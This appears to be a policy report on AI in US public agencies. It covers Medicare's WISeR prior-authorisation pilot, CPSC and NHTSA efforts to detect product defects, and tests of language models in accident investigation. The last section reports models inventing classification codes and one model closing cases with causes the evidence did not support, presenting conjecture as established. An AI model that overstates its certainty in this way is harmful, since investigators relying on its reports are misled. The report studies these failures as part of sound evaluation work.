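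CMS argues that other parts of the design discourage wrongful refusals. It pays the contractor only once per patient for each service, however often the doctor resubmits, and the contractor bears the cost of every review. If the doctor succeeds on resubmission or appeal, CMS pays the contractor nothing. CMS also audits decisions, and can withhold all payment or remove a contractor.

These safeguards are real, but several depend on someone challenging the refusal. If doctors and patients let a third of wrongful refusals stand, the contractor earns $200 on each of those, or an average of $67 across all wrongful refusals, minus the cost of handling the challenges. The audits matter most for the refusals that nobody contests. In June 2026 lawmakers were still asking when CMS would publish the first audit and what performance would make it dismiss a contractor, according to a summary of their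 letter by the software firm TELCOR.

The incentive applies to the company, and nothing public shows that the company tells its clinicians to refuse good requests. But Hanson points out in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the contractors that usually process Medicare claims are paid for the cost of their reviews. CMS could have paid WISeR's contractors the same way.

### How often WISeR contractors refuse requests

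EFF sued CMS for records in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of over 800 more on 27 October.

Sources disagree on the number of refusals. EFF says that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the programme's first three months. Terzo, writing about the same September records, says that two contractors refused 5,944. The counts may cover different contractors, periods or stages of review, and neither shows what share of requests was refused.

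EFF also found that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in those months, but that does not show how many refusals were wrong. Independent clinicians would have to recheck a sample of both refusals and approvals to find out.

Virtix says most of its refusals happen because the documents do not yet show that the treatment meets the criteria. But CMS questioned the company's pattern of refusals in March.

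*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients have called the pilot "horrendous" and full of red tape. Little is public about how the contractors' AI works, so it is hard to tell how much it contributes to these problems. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the AI's accuracy, bias or tendency to invent information.

### Delays in the first months of WISeR

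Contractors are supposed to answer requests within 72 hours. Status reports in the EFF records describe many late answers, including one that took 83 days. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about problems. The October release contains these letters, and Hanson describes them and the replies.

| Contractor | State | Problem that CMS raised | Contractor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
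| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of refusals | None in the release |
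| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the release |

Most of these are ordinary administrative failures. In Arizona, Medicare refused to pay doctors who had obtained approval because of a billing mismatch, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software would be incomplete and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A high approval rate in Ohio during that period would therefore not show that the AI worked well.

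Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman in Washington state, needed a steroid injection for severe back pain that Medicare had previously covered without long delays. His request was refused in March, according to a report from Sen. Maria Cantwell's office. Hospital data in the report show that procedures that used to take two weeks were taking four to eight. The data come from only 16 hospitals in three systems, according to RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays*, and Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes the WISeR pilot.

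Virtix reports much faster turnaround than the hospitals do, saying its average fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week, around the middle of March. The hospitals' figures date from April, after that improvement, so the two seem to conflict, but they may measure different things. A contractor could answer each submission in half a day and the patient could still wait a month if the doctor had to find more records and resubmit twice. A useful measure for patients would run from the first request to the treatment or the final refusal.

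The letters show that CMS noticed problems early and demanded fixes, but the public learned about most of this through a lawsuit, about seven months after the last letter. Hanson is right that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

The approval process shows signs of improvement. The president of the Texas Medical Association called updates to it encouraging, according to the association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*. Doctors and suppliers whose requests are approved at least 80% of the time can now get a one-year exemption, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026).

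The exemption spares reliable doctors some paperwork, but it will distort later approval rates. Suppose half of all requests come from doctors with a 90% approval rate and half from doctors with a 50% rate. The overall rate is 70%, but it falls to 50% once the first group is exempt, even though the contractor judges requests exactly as before.

### Can CMS tell whether WISeR saves money?

Savings will also be difficult to measure. Skin substitutes account for much of the spending that WISeR targets, and CMS changed what Medicare pays for them nationwide on the day the programme began. CMS expects that change alone to cut spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*. If the price change cuts spending from $100 to $10, and advance approval then prevents a third of the remaining use, spending falls by $93.33, but WISeR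 is responsible for only $3.33 of that. Comparing the six states with similar states outside the programme would largely remove this problem, because the new prices apply everywhere, but it would not show whether the treatments that patients went without were wasteful.

A June 2025 CMS planning document obtained by EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions to the programme. A wrongful refusal or a wait of several weeks could do far more harm with these services than with most of those now in the programme.

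In May 2026 GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice that launched WISeR to Congress before it took effect. GAO also found that the notice in effect gave the companies authority to decide certain Medicare claims, which is hard to reconcile with CMS's description of them as applying existing coverage rules under its supervision. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme. A House committee approved a bill in June to cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. Congress instead passed a temporary spending law, which runs until 11 December and left WISeR in operation.

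## Can AI find dangerous products sooner?

There is little evidence of how well software finds dangerous products in practice, though it seems well suited to spotting them among thousands of complaints and injury reports. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has published plans for using AI that include no accuracy figures, and the developers of a promising method for cars have tested it in detail on only one defect.

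### From an injury to a recall

The CPSC learns of hazards in three main ways. Consumers can report them on its website, SaferProducts.gov. Trained hospital workers report injuries involving consumer products through the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records*. Firms must report immediately if they have information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, as Potomac Law Group's *New CPSC Takes Shape* explains.

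If staff think a product may be dangerous, they open a case, gather evidence and make a preliminary determination. The agency then either negotiates a corrective action plan with the firm, which usually includes a recall, or warns the public itself. A firm can contest a recall.

According to CPSC's *Agency Financial Report* (2026), staff made the preliminary determination within 85 business days in nearly 91% of fiscal 2025 cases in hazard classes A to C. That figure excludes cases handled under a faster procedure for firms that volunteer a recall. In 97.4% of cases, the agency accepted a plan or issued a public notice within another 90 days. A case that met both targets could still take about seven months.

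These targets cover only the time after staff open a case. If reports about a heater had been arriving for three years before anyone connected them, those years would not count. AI that detects patterns could shorten that delay, but the agency's published targets would not show the improvement.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handles vehicle defects in a similar way. Its staff screen owners' complaints and manufacturers' data, then open a preliminary evaluation and, if necessary, a longer engineering analysis. Manufacturers start many recalls without an NHTSA investigation.

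### What the CPSC uses now and what it plans

Brien Lorenze signed CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 25 August 2026, when he was the agency's executive director and chief AI officer. CPSC staff wrote the document, and the Commission has not approved it. Lorenze became a commissioner two weeks after signing it, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

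| Tool | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot, for drafting, summarising, analysis and programming | In use |
| Machine-learning models that classify products and fill in missing data | Developed |
| Automatic sorting and summarising of incoming information | Planned |
| Assistant that searches the agency's records | Planned |
| Analysis and summaries of injury data | Planned |
| AI for choosing risky imports to inspect | Planned |
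| Assistant for evaluating evidence about product samples | Planned |

The strategy lists the last five tools as examples from an inventory meant to guide future investment, without giving a status for each. "Planned" is therefore the most natural reading, though some work may have begun.

Even the existing models could affect what investigators notice. If 12 reports describe the same heater catching fire and a model misfiles four of them under power strips, staff reviewing heater reports will see only eight. The agency has not published the models' error rates.

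In July 2026 the CPSC (2026) announced a new version of its hospital injury data system, NEISS-R, which it expects to be fully in effect by the beginning of 2027. The number of records will rise from about 400,000 a year to roughly 2 million, and coverage from 36 states to all 50, according to Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026). A contractor, Konza Health, will filter electronic health records from 100 hospitals and send the agency the data it needs. The agency will then use AI to check the data and look for patterns that point to new hazards, according to Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026).

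The old system produces tens of thousands of erroneous data points a year, so automation might improve the quality of the data as well as the quantity. But trends will be hard to interpret at first. If a heater appears in 40 of 400,000 records one year and 200 of 2 million the next, its count has risen fivefold but its share of injuries has not changed. The existing hospitals form a nationally representative sample, according to the National Consumers League's *NCL sounds the alarm about the weakening of vital product safety database*. Hospitals join the new system voluntarily, so the agency will have to check that those taking part still represent the country. Running both systems for a year would help it tell a new hazard from a change in how the data are collected.

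### Imports, samples and online reviews

AI could be especially useful at ports, where staff can inspect very little of what arrives. About 140 million shipments of children's products entered the country in fiscal 2024, and in August 2025 the agency had staff at only 23 of 328 ports, according to GAO's *Opportunities to Strengthen Oversight of Toxic Substances in Children's Products* (2026). The agency completed about 67,000 product examinations in fiscal 2025. Even if each had covered a different shipment of children's products, the agency would have examined only about one in 2,100.

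The agency already uses customs data to target risky shipments, so a new AI model should have to beat the current method, not random selection. The model also needs accurate information about the shipments. The agency planned to require importers to file product and testing details electronically from July 2026, but GAO found in January that it had no plan for ensuring that the filings were accurate and on time. The agency agreed to develop one. It should also inspect some shipments at random, because selective inspections can bias a model just as selective fraud checks can.

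The sample assistant would help compliance officers prepare, summarise and evaluate evidence on two different questions. The first is whether a product breaks a specific rule. For example, a children's product may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead, so software only has to compare a laboratory result with the limit. The second is whether a defect creates a substantial hazard, which depends on the pattern of the defect, the number of products sold and the severity of the risk. Competent officers could disagree about the second question, and a summary that left out one serious burn could change their answer.

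The strategy requires extra testing, documentation and human oversight for high-impact AI, but does not specify which of the listed tools count as high-impact. Import screening and the sample assistant seem the most likely to count, because they could influence whether a product stays on sale.

The agency also wants to look for hazards in online reviews and social media, Lorenze and Acting Chairman Peter Feldman said at a public meeting in August 2025, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *CPSC Signals Shift to AI-Driven Product Safety Oversight* (2025). The Center for Data Innovation's *CPSC Should Leverage AI to Modernize Product Safety* (2025) suggests tracking the sentiment of reviews, so that a sudden run of complaints that a toy "caused a rash" would alert the agency. In that example, though, the mention of a rash is a more useful clue than the negative sentiment, because customers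 also complain angrily about late deliveries and ugly colours, and a parent may calmly mention in a four-star review that a crib rail came loose.

Software can do better by looking for descriptions of danger. In *Auto-detection of safety issues in baby products* (2018), Bleaney and colleagues trained a model to rank Amazon reviews, and 33 of the top 50 described a safety issue. That result does not show how many dangerous products the model missed. Current language models would probably do better, but the agency would still need to measure both false alarms and missed hazards.

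### More reports and fewer staff

The CPSC is introducing these tools after losing 80 of its 525 employees, or 15%, in fiscal 2025. The CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) reports that support staff fell by more than 20%, while the field, scientific and laboratory staff who inspect and test products fell by about 8%. The agency needs support staff to buy, secure and maintain new software.

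Over the same year, reports of harm rose from about 509,000 to 681,000, or from roughly 970 per employee to 1,530. This is only a crude measure of workload, since most employees do not read these reports, but it shows why automatic sorting appeals to the agency.

The inspector general supports the modernisation and says it could make the agency much more effective. But he warns that the agency cannot meet current and future demands with its existing IT resources and still lacks an effective information security programme. The security gap is serious because the agency is about to receive data from millions of health records. The budget is unlikely to help. The agency requested $135 million for fiscal 2027, with staffing steady at 459 full-time equivalents, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026). Its appropriation for fiscal 2025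 was $150.9 million.

In CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died*, two former commissioners say the cuts are hurting consumers. The CPSC points to the record 542 recalls and warnings it issued in 2025, 32% more than the year before.

That record does not show that the agency is finding hidden defects sooner. Recalls alone rose by 28%, but the number of units recalled fell by half, according to Product Safety Letter, so the average recall was about 60% smaller. The newsletter suggests that the agency may be catching products before they spread widely, but the agency might also be recalling more products that never sold many units. Nearly half of the recalls involved violations of federal rules, compared with about 14% between 2016 and 2020. Staff can often establish a violation by testing one sample, without waiting for a pattern of injuries.

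### How to monitor car complaints

Early detection is easier to test on cars because NHTSA publishes about two million complaint records that identify the model and the component. *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry* (Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to look for unusual rises in complaints. The paper comes from a vehicle-safety conference whose proceedings NHTSA hosts.

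Raw complaint counts are misleading because popular cars attract more complaints, so the researchers compare shares of complaints instead. The Honda Accord, for example, has more engine complaints than the Land Rover Discovery, but by share the Accord looks fairly reliable and the Discovery shows a clear jump.

For each model and component, they count the complaints over the past year, *C*, and calculate an indicator:

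indicator = log(*C*) × *D*.

*D* is a standardised difference, which measures how far the model's share of complaints is above or below the norm, in units of ordinary variation. The logarithm gives more weight to differences backed by more complaints, but not in direct proportion. A single complaint always gives an indicator of zero, because log(1) = 0.

The formula printed for the shares seems to contain a mistake. It compares the model's share of all complaints about a component with the component's share of all complaints, and these have different denominators. If the Cobalt accounted for 2% of all electrical complaints, and electrical complaints made up 12% of complaints about all cars, the Cobalt would look unusually good even if most of its own complaints were electrical. It would make more sense to compare the electrical share of the Cobalt's complaints with the 12%. The researchers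 may have done this in their code, but the paper doesn't make that clear.

The researchers then convert the indicator into the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it, so an indicator of zero becomes 0.5. They average this probability over 180 days and flag the model if they are at least 99% confident that the average is above 0.65. They merge flagged periods less than a year apart and drop events that average fewer than three complaints. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then summarises the complaints for human readers but plays no part in detecting events.

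A small difference can meet the threshold of 0.65, which corresponds to an indicator of about 0.385. With 20 complaints and a natural logarithm, log(*C*) is about 3.0, so a standardised difference of 0.13 is enough. This is below 0.2, which is commonly considered a small difference.

The table illustrates this for a steady indicator when 12% of all complaints are electrical. The paper does not specify which logarithm or which formula for *D* it uses, so the table uses the natural logarithm and a standard formula.

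| Electrical complaints in a year | Minimum difference (*D*) | Electrical share of the model's complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 19.8% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 16.2% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 14.7% |
| 500 | 0.06 | 14.0% |

The model in the second row has about 124 complaints in total. At the normal rate, about 15 of them would be electrical, so five more would reach the threshold of 20. Chance alone would produce at least 20 electrical complaints about one time in ten.

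The 180-day test is meant to filter out such flukes, but it is weaker than it looks. Each day's indicator uses the past year's complaints, so consecutive days' figures share almost all their data. A chance cluster of complaints in March will still raise the indicator in September. If the test treats the 180 daily figures as independent, it will greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

The method found 15,490 events in NHTSA complaints between 1996 and 2025, or about ten a week. Half involved eight or fewer complaints. The average event lasted 798 days, so about 1,150 would have been open on a typical day. An agency would need a further way to rank the events before using them to choose investigations.

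Jones and colleagues also searched two repair forums, which is relevant to the CPSC's plans for social media. They found only 321 events, but in fewer than 25,000 posts. The rate was about 13 events per 1,000 posts, compared with about 7.5 per 1,000 NHTSA complaints, so forums may still be useful despite the low total. The team is now collecting posts from about 40 forums for particular makes of car.

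### The General Motors ignition-switch test

The researchers tested the method on General Motors' faulty ignition switches. The switches could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine, disabled the airbags and cut power to the steering and brakes. GM engineers knew of the problem by 2004–05, but the company did not start recalling vehicles until February 2014. The recalls eventually covered nearly 30 million vehicles, and the defect was linked to at least 124 deaths.

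The method found at least one event before the recall for 19 of the 24 recalled models. The 29 events it found began an average of 7.43 years before the recall, with lead times ranging from 25 days to 16.3 years. The average counts some models several times, so it is not the typical time between a model's first warning and its recall.

Some of the results are encouraging. The method flagged two cars central to the scandal, the Saturn Ion in May 2004 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in June 2006. The Cobalt flag was based on 29 complaints over 12 months. An investigator who followed up either flag might have found the defect years before the recalls.

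The overall result is much less convincing, because the researchers knew which defect they were looking for. They started with the recalled models, selected electrical events and kept those whose summaries contained the word "ignition". An official in 2004 would not have had a list of recalled models. The electrical category also includes lights and sensors, and some of the summaries described only general electrical trouble.

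One of the earliest detections was probably a false match. The method flagged the Pontiac Grand Prix in February 2001, 13 years before GM's ignition-switch recall. But that recall covered the Grand Prix from model years 2004 to 2008, so the 2001 complaints must have been about older cars.

The timing is also weaker evidence than Jones and colleagues suggest. They emphasise that 62% of the early events occurred in 2001–2007, when GM supposedly knew about the defect, but by their own account GM learned of it in 2004–05. And if events were spread evenly from the start of 2001 to the recall, about 53% would fall in 2001–2007 anyway.

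A control group would make the test far more informative. The researchers could choose 24 similar models that never had an ignition recall and search their events the same way. Finding early "ignition" events in 19 recalled models would be impressive if only three of the control models also had them, but would mean little if 17 did.

The method also did not flag five recalled models until after the recall, perhaps because fewer of them were sold. Nobody knows how many of the 15,490 events were false alarms. A complaint spike that never led to a recall might reflect a harmless nuisance, or a dangerous defect that the agency missed. The researchers recommend that experts review a random sample of events to estimate the proportions. They acknowledge these gaps and describe their result as a proof of concept. Three of the four authors list an affiliation with DrivePulse, a company in this business,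 which is another reason for an independent test.

### When a model sees the future

Jones and colleagues distrust earlier studies that report high accuracy at predicting recalls. Those studies often split their data at random into training and test sets, so a model can be trained on information from after the events it is tested on.

For example, a model might train on Cobalt complaints from March 2014, when owners had heard about the recall and were writing about ignition switches. It could easily predict the recall from complaints made in 2013. An agency using the model in 2013 would not have had the later complaints, so the test would overstate the model's accuracy.

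A fair test trains the model only on data available up to a certain date and checks its predictions against what happened next. Every input has to follow the same rule, including component labels that staff corrected after an investigation. Jones's team contacted the researchers whose studies it doubted but received no reply.

The team's own method does not train on recalls, so it avoids this problem. But its designers chose their thresholds after exploring the historical data, and they selected the GM events with hindsight. The best test would be to publish each month's flags as they appear and count how many lead to a confirmed defect.

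### Is detection the bottleneck?

Earlier warnings would save lives only if NHTSA acted on them. Audits by the Transportation Department's inspector general suggest that the agency has had trouble both noticing defects and investigating them.

A 2015 audit, carried out after the GM recalls, found serious weaknesses in how the agency handled complaints. One employee initially screened about 330 complaints a day and set aside roughly nine in ten. Even eight hours of uninterrupted screening would allow less than a minute and a half per complaint. Software could improve on this by reading every complaint in full and comparing it with all the others.

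Yet NHTSA staff had noticed a problem with the GM cars long before 2014. In September 2007 the head of the team that screened defects proposed investigating airbags that failed to deploy in Cobalts and Ions, according to a congressional committee's 2014 memo. The proposal cited 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 reports from the manufacturer. A panel decided that November not to open an investigation. The 2007 proposal weakens the argument by Jones and colleagues that their method found signals the agency's experts had missed. A flag on the Cobalt's electrical system in 2006 might have strengthened the case for an investigation, but the same panel might equally have decided against one.

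The agency had also failed to connect the airbag failures to the ignition switch. The 2015 audit found that staff had overlooked a state trooper's report that identified the switch as a possible reason why the airbags in a crashed Cobalt did not deploy. A language model that searched crash reports for possible causes might have brought the trooper's explanation to an engineer's attention, which counting complaints would not have done. There is no public evidence that anyone has tested a model on NHTSA's files from that period.

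The inspector general found that by 2023 the defects office had improved its data systems but was still missing its own deadlines for investigations. More flags could make these delays worse. If the office can finish 40 investigations a year and a new tool leads it to open 60, the backlog grows by 20 a year. The tool would still help if it led the office to use its 40 investigations on defects that are more dangerous. One simulation study that Jones's team cites found that a large volume of complaints can delay recalls.

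Agencies could find out where delays occur by recording when the first relevant report arrived, when staff noticed the pattern, when they opened a case and when the recall began. Better detection is worth buying if most of the time passes before anyone notices the pattern, but more engineers would probably help more if most of it passes during the investigation.

### Finding recalled goods still on sale

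Software can find dangerous products more easily after a recall, because the products to look for have already been identified. US law bans the sale of recalled products, but they still turn up on online marketplaces, often second-hand. The Center for Data Innovation proposes using software to compare official photographs of recalled products with the pictures in sellers' listings.

The European Commission has run a web crawler for a similar purpose since 2022. It takes alerts from Safety Gate, the EU's warning system for dangerous products, and searches websites for matching offers. National authorities can then check the results and have listings removed.

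A match is much stronger evidence than a rise in complaints, because an official has already decided that the recalled product is dangerous. But the match may still be wrong. A recall might cover only heaters made between January and June, while the listing shows the front of the heater and the date code is on the back, so someone has to ask the seller for the date. The crawler may also miss a recalled baby rocker that a parent has photographed under a blanket and advertised as "baby seat, good condition".

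The number of listings a crawler finds is therefore a poor measure of its success. To test a crawler properly, inspectors could search a marketplace by hand for a sample of recalled products and see what share of those listings the crawler had also found. They would also need to check how many of its matches were recalled units, and how many removed listings reappeared a week later.

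## Can AI help establish why an accident happened?

Accident investigators usually have to explain one event from whatever evidence survived it, whereas recall staff look for a pattern across thousands of reports. Language models can help investigators sort old reports, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has begun using one to transcribe recordings. There is much less evidence that models can work out what caused an accident. Researchers have tested this on closed cases, where investigators had already decided which facts belonged in the report. In some tests, the model could probably read the investigators' conclusions too.

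### From wreckage to recommendations

Investigators start by examining the site and the wreckage. They gather recordings, maintenance records and witness interviews, reconstruct the sequence of events and try to rule out other explanations. The draft report then goes through several rounds of checks before the board settles on a probable cause. According to the doctoral thesis *LLM-Driven Life-Cycle Accident Investigation in General Aviation* (Liu, 2025), this typically takes 12 to 24 months for general aviation, which covers most civil flying outside the airlines.

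In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 near Portland, Oregon. The NTSB completed its investigation in June 2025 and found that four bolts meant to secure the plug were missing when the airline received the aircraft, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). The missing bolts explain why the panel came off, but a useful recommendation must also address how the aircraft left the factory without them.

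The board adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025, 18% more than the year before, and issued 131 new recommendations, so most reports led to none. It sometimes makes recommendations before the final report. After a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, the board issued urgent recommendations that March, about ten months before it finished the investigation. A tool that sped up the early analysis could therefore be valuable even if it never identified a probable cause.

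### Sorting, extracting and inferring

In an investigation, AI could sort past reports, extract facts from evidence, or infer causes. If an old report states that the engine stopped because the pilot forgot to switch fuel tanks, a model sorts it correctly by filing it under "fuel management". This would help an investigator find similar accidents.

Extracting facts means finding them in the raw evidence, such as a line in a long maintenance log recording that a mechanic replaced the fuel selector in March. It also includes transcribing interviews and cockpit recordings.

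To infer a cause, the model would have to explain a wreck with an empty left fuel tank, a half-full right tank and a selector stuck between the two. The pilot may have switched tanks too late, the selector may have jammed, or the impact may have moved it. An investigator has to work out which examination would distinguish between these explanations, and whether the surviving evidence is enough to choose one. Whoever wrote the old report had already done this work, so filing the report correctly does not show that a model could do it.

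Several studies do not clearly distinguish these tasks. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) tests a small language model on 7,207 NTSB accident narratives from 2000 to 2020. The researchers withheld the board's statement of probable cause but gave the model the investigators' own written analysis. The test can show whether the model extracts facts from finished prose, which is much easier than extracting them from logs, photographs and interviews.

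*Advanced Crash Causation Analysis for Freeway Safety* (2025) trained the model Llama 3 8B on more than 200 traffic-safety studies, then used it to explain real road crashes. In one example, the model named alcohol as a major cause of a crash whose record already showed that the driver was drunk. In another, it attributed the crash to speeding and aggressive driving, and cited clear weather as further evidence that the driver was at fault. Traffic-safety researchers who answered a questionnaire largely agreed with the model. Their agreement is weak evidence that the model can infer causes, because experts will naturally agree with an answer already in the crash record.

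### How well models classify human error

Investigators and researchers often classify human error with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). It covers unsafe acts, such as mishandling the controls, and the conditions behind them, such as fatigue or poor training. It also covers supervision and the organisation, but the studies below leave those out because general aviation accidents often involve a private pilot flying alone.

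Liu gave GPT-4o witness accounts of 835 US accidents and had it decide whether each of ten HFACS categories applied. The answer key came from two human-factors experts, who had translated the board's official findings into the same categories. Liu's best method was to ask the model one question at a time, and the table shows five of the ten results for that method.

| Category | Share of true cases found | Share of "yes" answers that were right | F1 score |
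|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based error | 89% | 91% | 90 |
| Error of judgment | 92% | 47% | 62 |
| Deliberate departure from the rules | 18% | 100% | 30 |
| Lapse of attention or awareness | 71% | 21% | 33 |
| Inadequate training or experience | 66% | 39% | 49 |

The result for skill-based errors is the least impressive, although it looks the best. Liu's figures imply that about 85% of the accidents involved such an error, so a program that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 score of 92.

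The model gave attention as a cause far too often, and only about one in five of those answers was right. Liu argues that missing a real cause early is worse than raising a false one, because investigators can rule out the false one later. That is reasonable if leads are easy to check, but an investigator who cannot test whether a pilot was distracted may be left with a plausible explanation in which the pilot was at fault.

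The model also rarely recognised deliberate rule-breaking. Liu suggests that witnesses are reluctant to report it. If so, a better model would not help much.

*Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2025) used Liu's dataset for a stricter test, in which a model had to give exactly the right set of codes for an accident. GPT-5-mini did this in 7% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12%. A small Llama model that the researchers had trained for the task reached 18%. GPT-5-mini and the Llama model each got at least one code right in 88% of cases, and Gemini did in 83%, but a program that always gave the code for skill-based error would probably score about as well on this measure.

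A typical mistake was inventing codes that do not exist in HFACS. Ahmadi and colleagues penalised the small model for this during training, but the later penalties still correspond to roughly one invented code per answer. Ordinary software can reject a code that is not on the official list, but it cannot tell when a real code doesn't fit the accident. In the final test, about half of the codes the trained model assigned were wrong. All these models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

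### Do the experts agree with one another?

A low score may mean that the model is bad at the task, or that the categories are so vague that competent people would also disagree. On 100 of the accidents, Liu compared GPT-4o with human experts who also worked only from the witness accounts. The model's average score was slightly higher. It did somewhat better on unsafe acts and environmental conditions, and somewhat worse on the pilot's condition, planning and training. *Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, presents this as the model surpassing experts on certain human errors.

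The comparison does not show that the model investigates as well as an expert. The answer key was based on everything the board's investigators had learned, including physical evidence, while the model and the experts had only the witness accounts. Liu also gives no figure for how often the experts agreed with one another. Still, the result undermines the suggestion by Ahmadi and colleagues, who did not test any human experts, that such experts can easily do this kind of classification.

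Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Accuracy is Not Agreement*, did measure agreement between experts, on a question that sounds much simpler. Four specialists read 50 police narratives of road crashes in Iowa and decided whether each crash was related to an intersection. Two experts gave the same answer only about 62.5% of the time on average. The usual measure, kappa, adjusts for agreement by chance:

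kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.125 / 0.5, or 0.25. The paper gives this value for the experts' agreement, but it also gives 0.20, 0.52 and 0.58. A kappa of 0.58 would require the experts to agree about 79% of the time, so the paper's figures need caution.

The same problem affects the paper's claim that language models agreed with the experts on 91% to 94% of narratives. When four experts split three to one, a model can match at most three of them. If pairs of experts agree only 62.5% of the time, a model can match individual experts at most about 81% of the time on average. The researchers may have compared the models with the majority verdict, which would hide much of the disagreement among the experts.

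Individual experts matched the code on the official crash form in 49% to 67% of cases, while the most accurate model matched it in 83% of a larger set. The experts had to rely on narratives that averaged 38 words. The model had trained on official codes, so its high score may just reflect how police officers tend to fill in the form.

### Did the model already have the answer?

Liu's second study comes closer to inferring causes. It covers 406 accidents and diagrams each one with arrows from causes to effects. In one case, a pilot diverted because of strong wind, drifted off line while landing, used too little rudder while trying to climb away, ran off the runway and hit a sign. The model had to identify the factors and the links between them.

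With the model Grok-3-beta, Liu's method found 91% of the factors but only 75% of the links, while a plain instruction found 86% and 63%. Links were harder to find than factors for every method. They are also the more important part of an explanation, because a list that contains "wind" and "too little rudder" does not show whether either one caused the accident.

Even these results may be too favourable. Liu removed investigators' speculation about causes from the narratives, but the method description lists the board's official findings and sequence of events among the model's inputs. The people who drew the correct diagrams used the same two sources. If the model received those sources unaltered, it could have copied many of the factors from them. In the runway case, the filtered narrative still contains a conclusion about cause, that the lack of rudder made the misalignment worse.

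A model may also repeat an official conclusion from its training data, because accident reports are public. Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025) used AI to analyse British Airways flight 5390, whose windscreen blew out in 1990. Aviation writers have discussed that accident for decades, so a correct explanation of it would be weak evidence of how well the same system would analyse a new accident.

Removing names and dates makes it harder for a model to remember a published case, but the Alaska Airlines accident would be easy to recognise from the door plug alone. As with predicting product recalls, a fairer test would use cases whose outcome is still unknown. The board could give a model the evidence from open investigations and compare its answers with the probable causes adopted months later. With more than 1,400 reports a year, it could collect a useful sample fairly quickly. The model would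 also have to deal with leads that turned out to be irrelevant, whereas published reports contain the facts that investigators thought relevant once they understood the accident.

### Knowing when the evidence is too thin

Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) present the best test of causal inference so far in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*. They converted official reports on aviation, rail, shipping, chemical and vehicle-defect cases into files of separate evidence items, withheld the conclusions and replaced identifying details. A model starts with a short brief and a few items, then requests more by title over several rounds. At the end, it must either state a cause and close the case, or leave it open and name the missing evidence.

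Leaving a case open is sometimes the right answer. In one test case, a small plane failed to climb and hit trees. A later test found low compression in one cylinder, but nobody supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash concluded that the precise reason could not be determined but still closed the case.

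Gemini identified the right cause in 84% of the 64 main test cases. But it also named a cause in 17 (41%) of the 41 cases that the official reports had left undetermined. With so few cases, the true rate at which it does this could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 57%.

| | Closed when the report found a cause | Left open when it did not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 58.5% | 79.3% |
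| Small model trained on example investigations | 44.9% | 93.5% | 69.2% |
| Same model after further training on when to close | 81.2% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| Rule based only on the source of the report | 78.3% | 87.8% | 83.0% |

The rule in the last row uses no evidence from the cases. It works because most of the NTSB and vehicle-defect cases in the dataset end without an established cause, while most reports from the other boards end with one. A model could therefore look like a careful investigator just by recognising which agency a file came from. The mix of outcomes reflects how the researchers built the dataset, so it does not show how often the NTSB finds a cause.

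Bi and colleagues therefore also removed the evidence on which a conclusion rested. Gemini still closed 93% of these cases, compared with 100% when the researchers removed the same number of less important items. The smaller model's closure rate, after its training on example investigations, fell much further, from 52% to 26%. Gemini may have been overconfident or remembered some of the accidents. The remaining evidence may also have been sufficient, because another AI model had chosen which items counted as essential and could have misjudged them.

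Gemini also often presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. One AI judge, GPT-6 Sol, identified this problem in 91% of Gemini's answers, while another, Claude Sonnet 5, identified it in 55%. Such a large disagreement makes either percentage hard to rely on. The count of 17 wrongly closed cases is more reliable because it depends only on whether the model closed the case.

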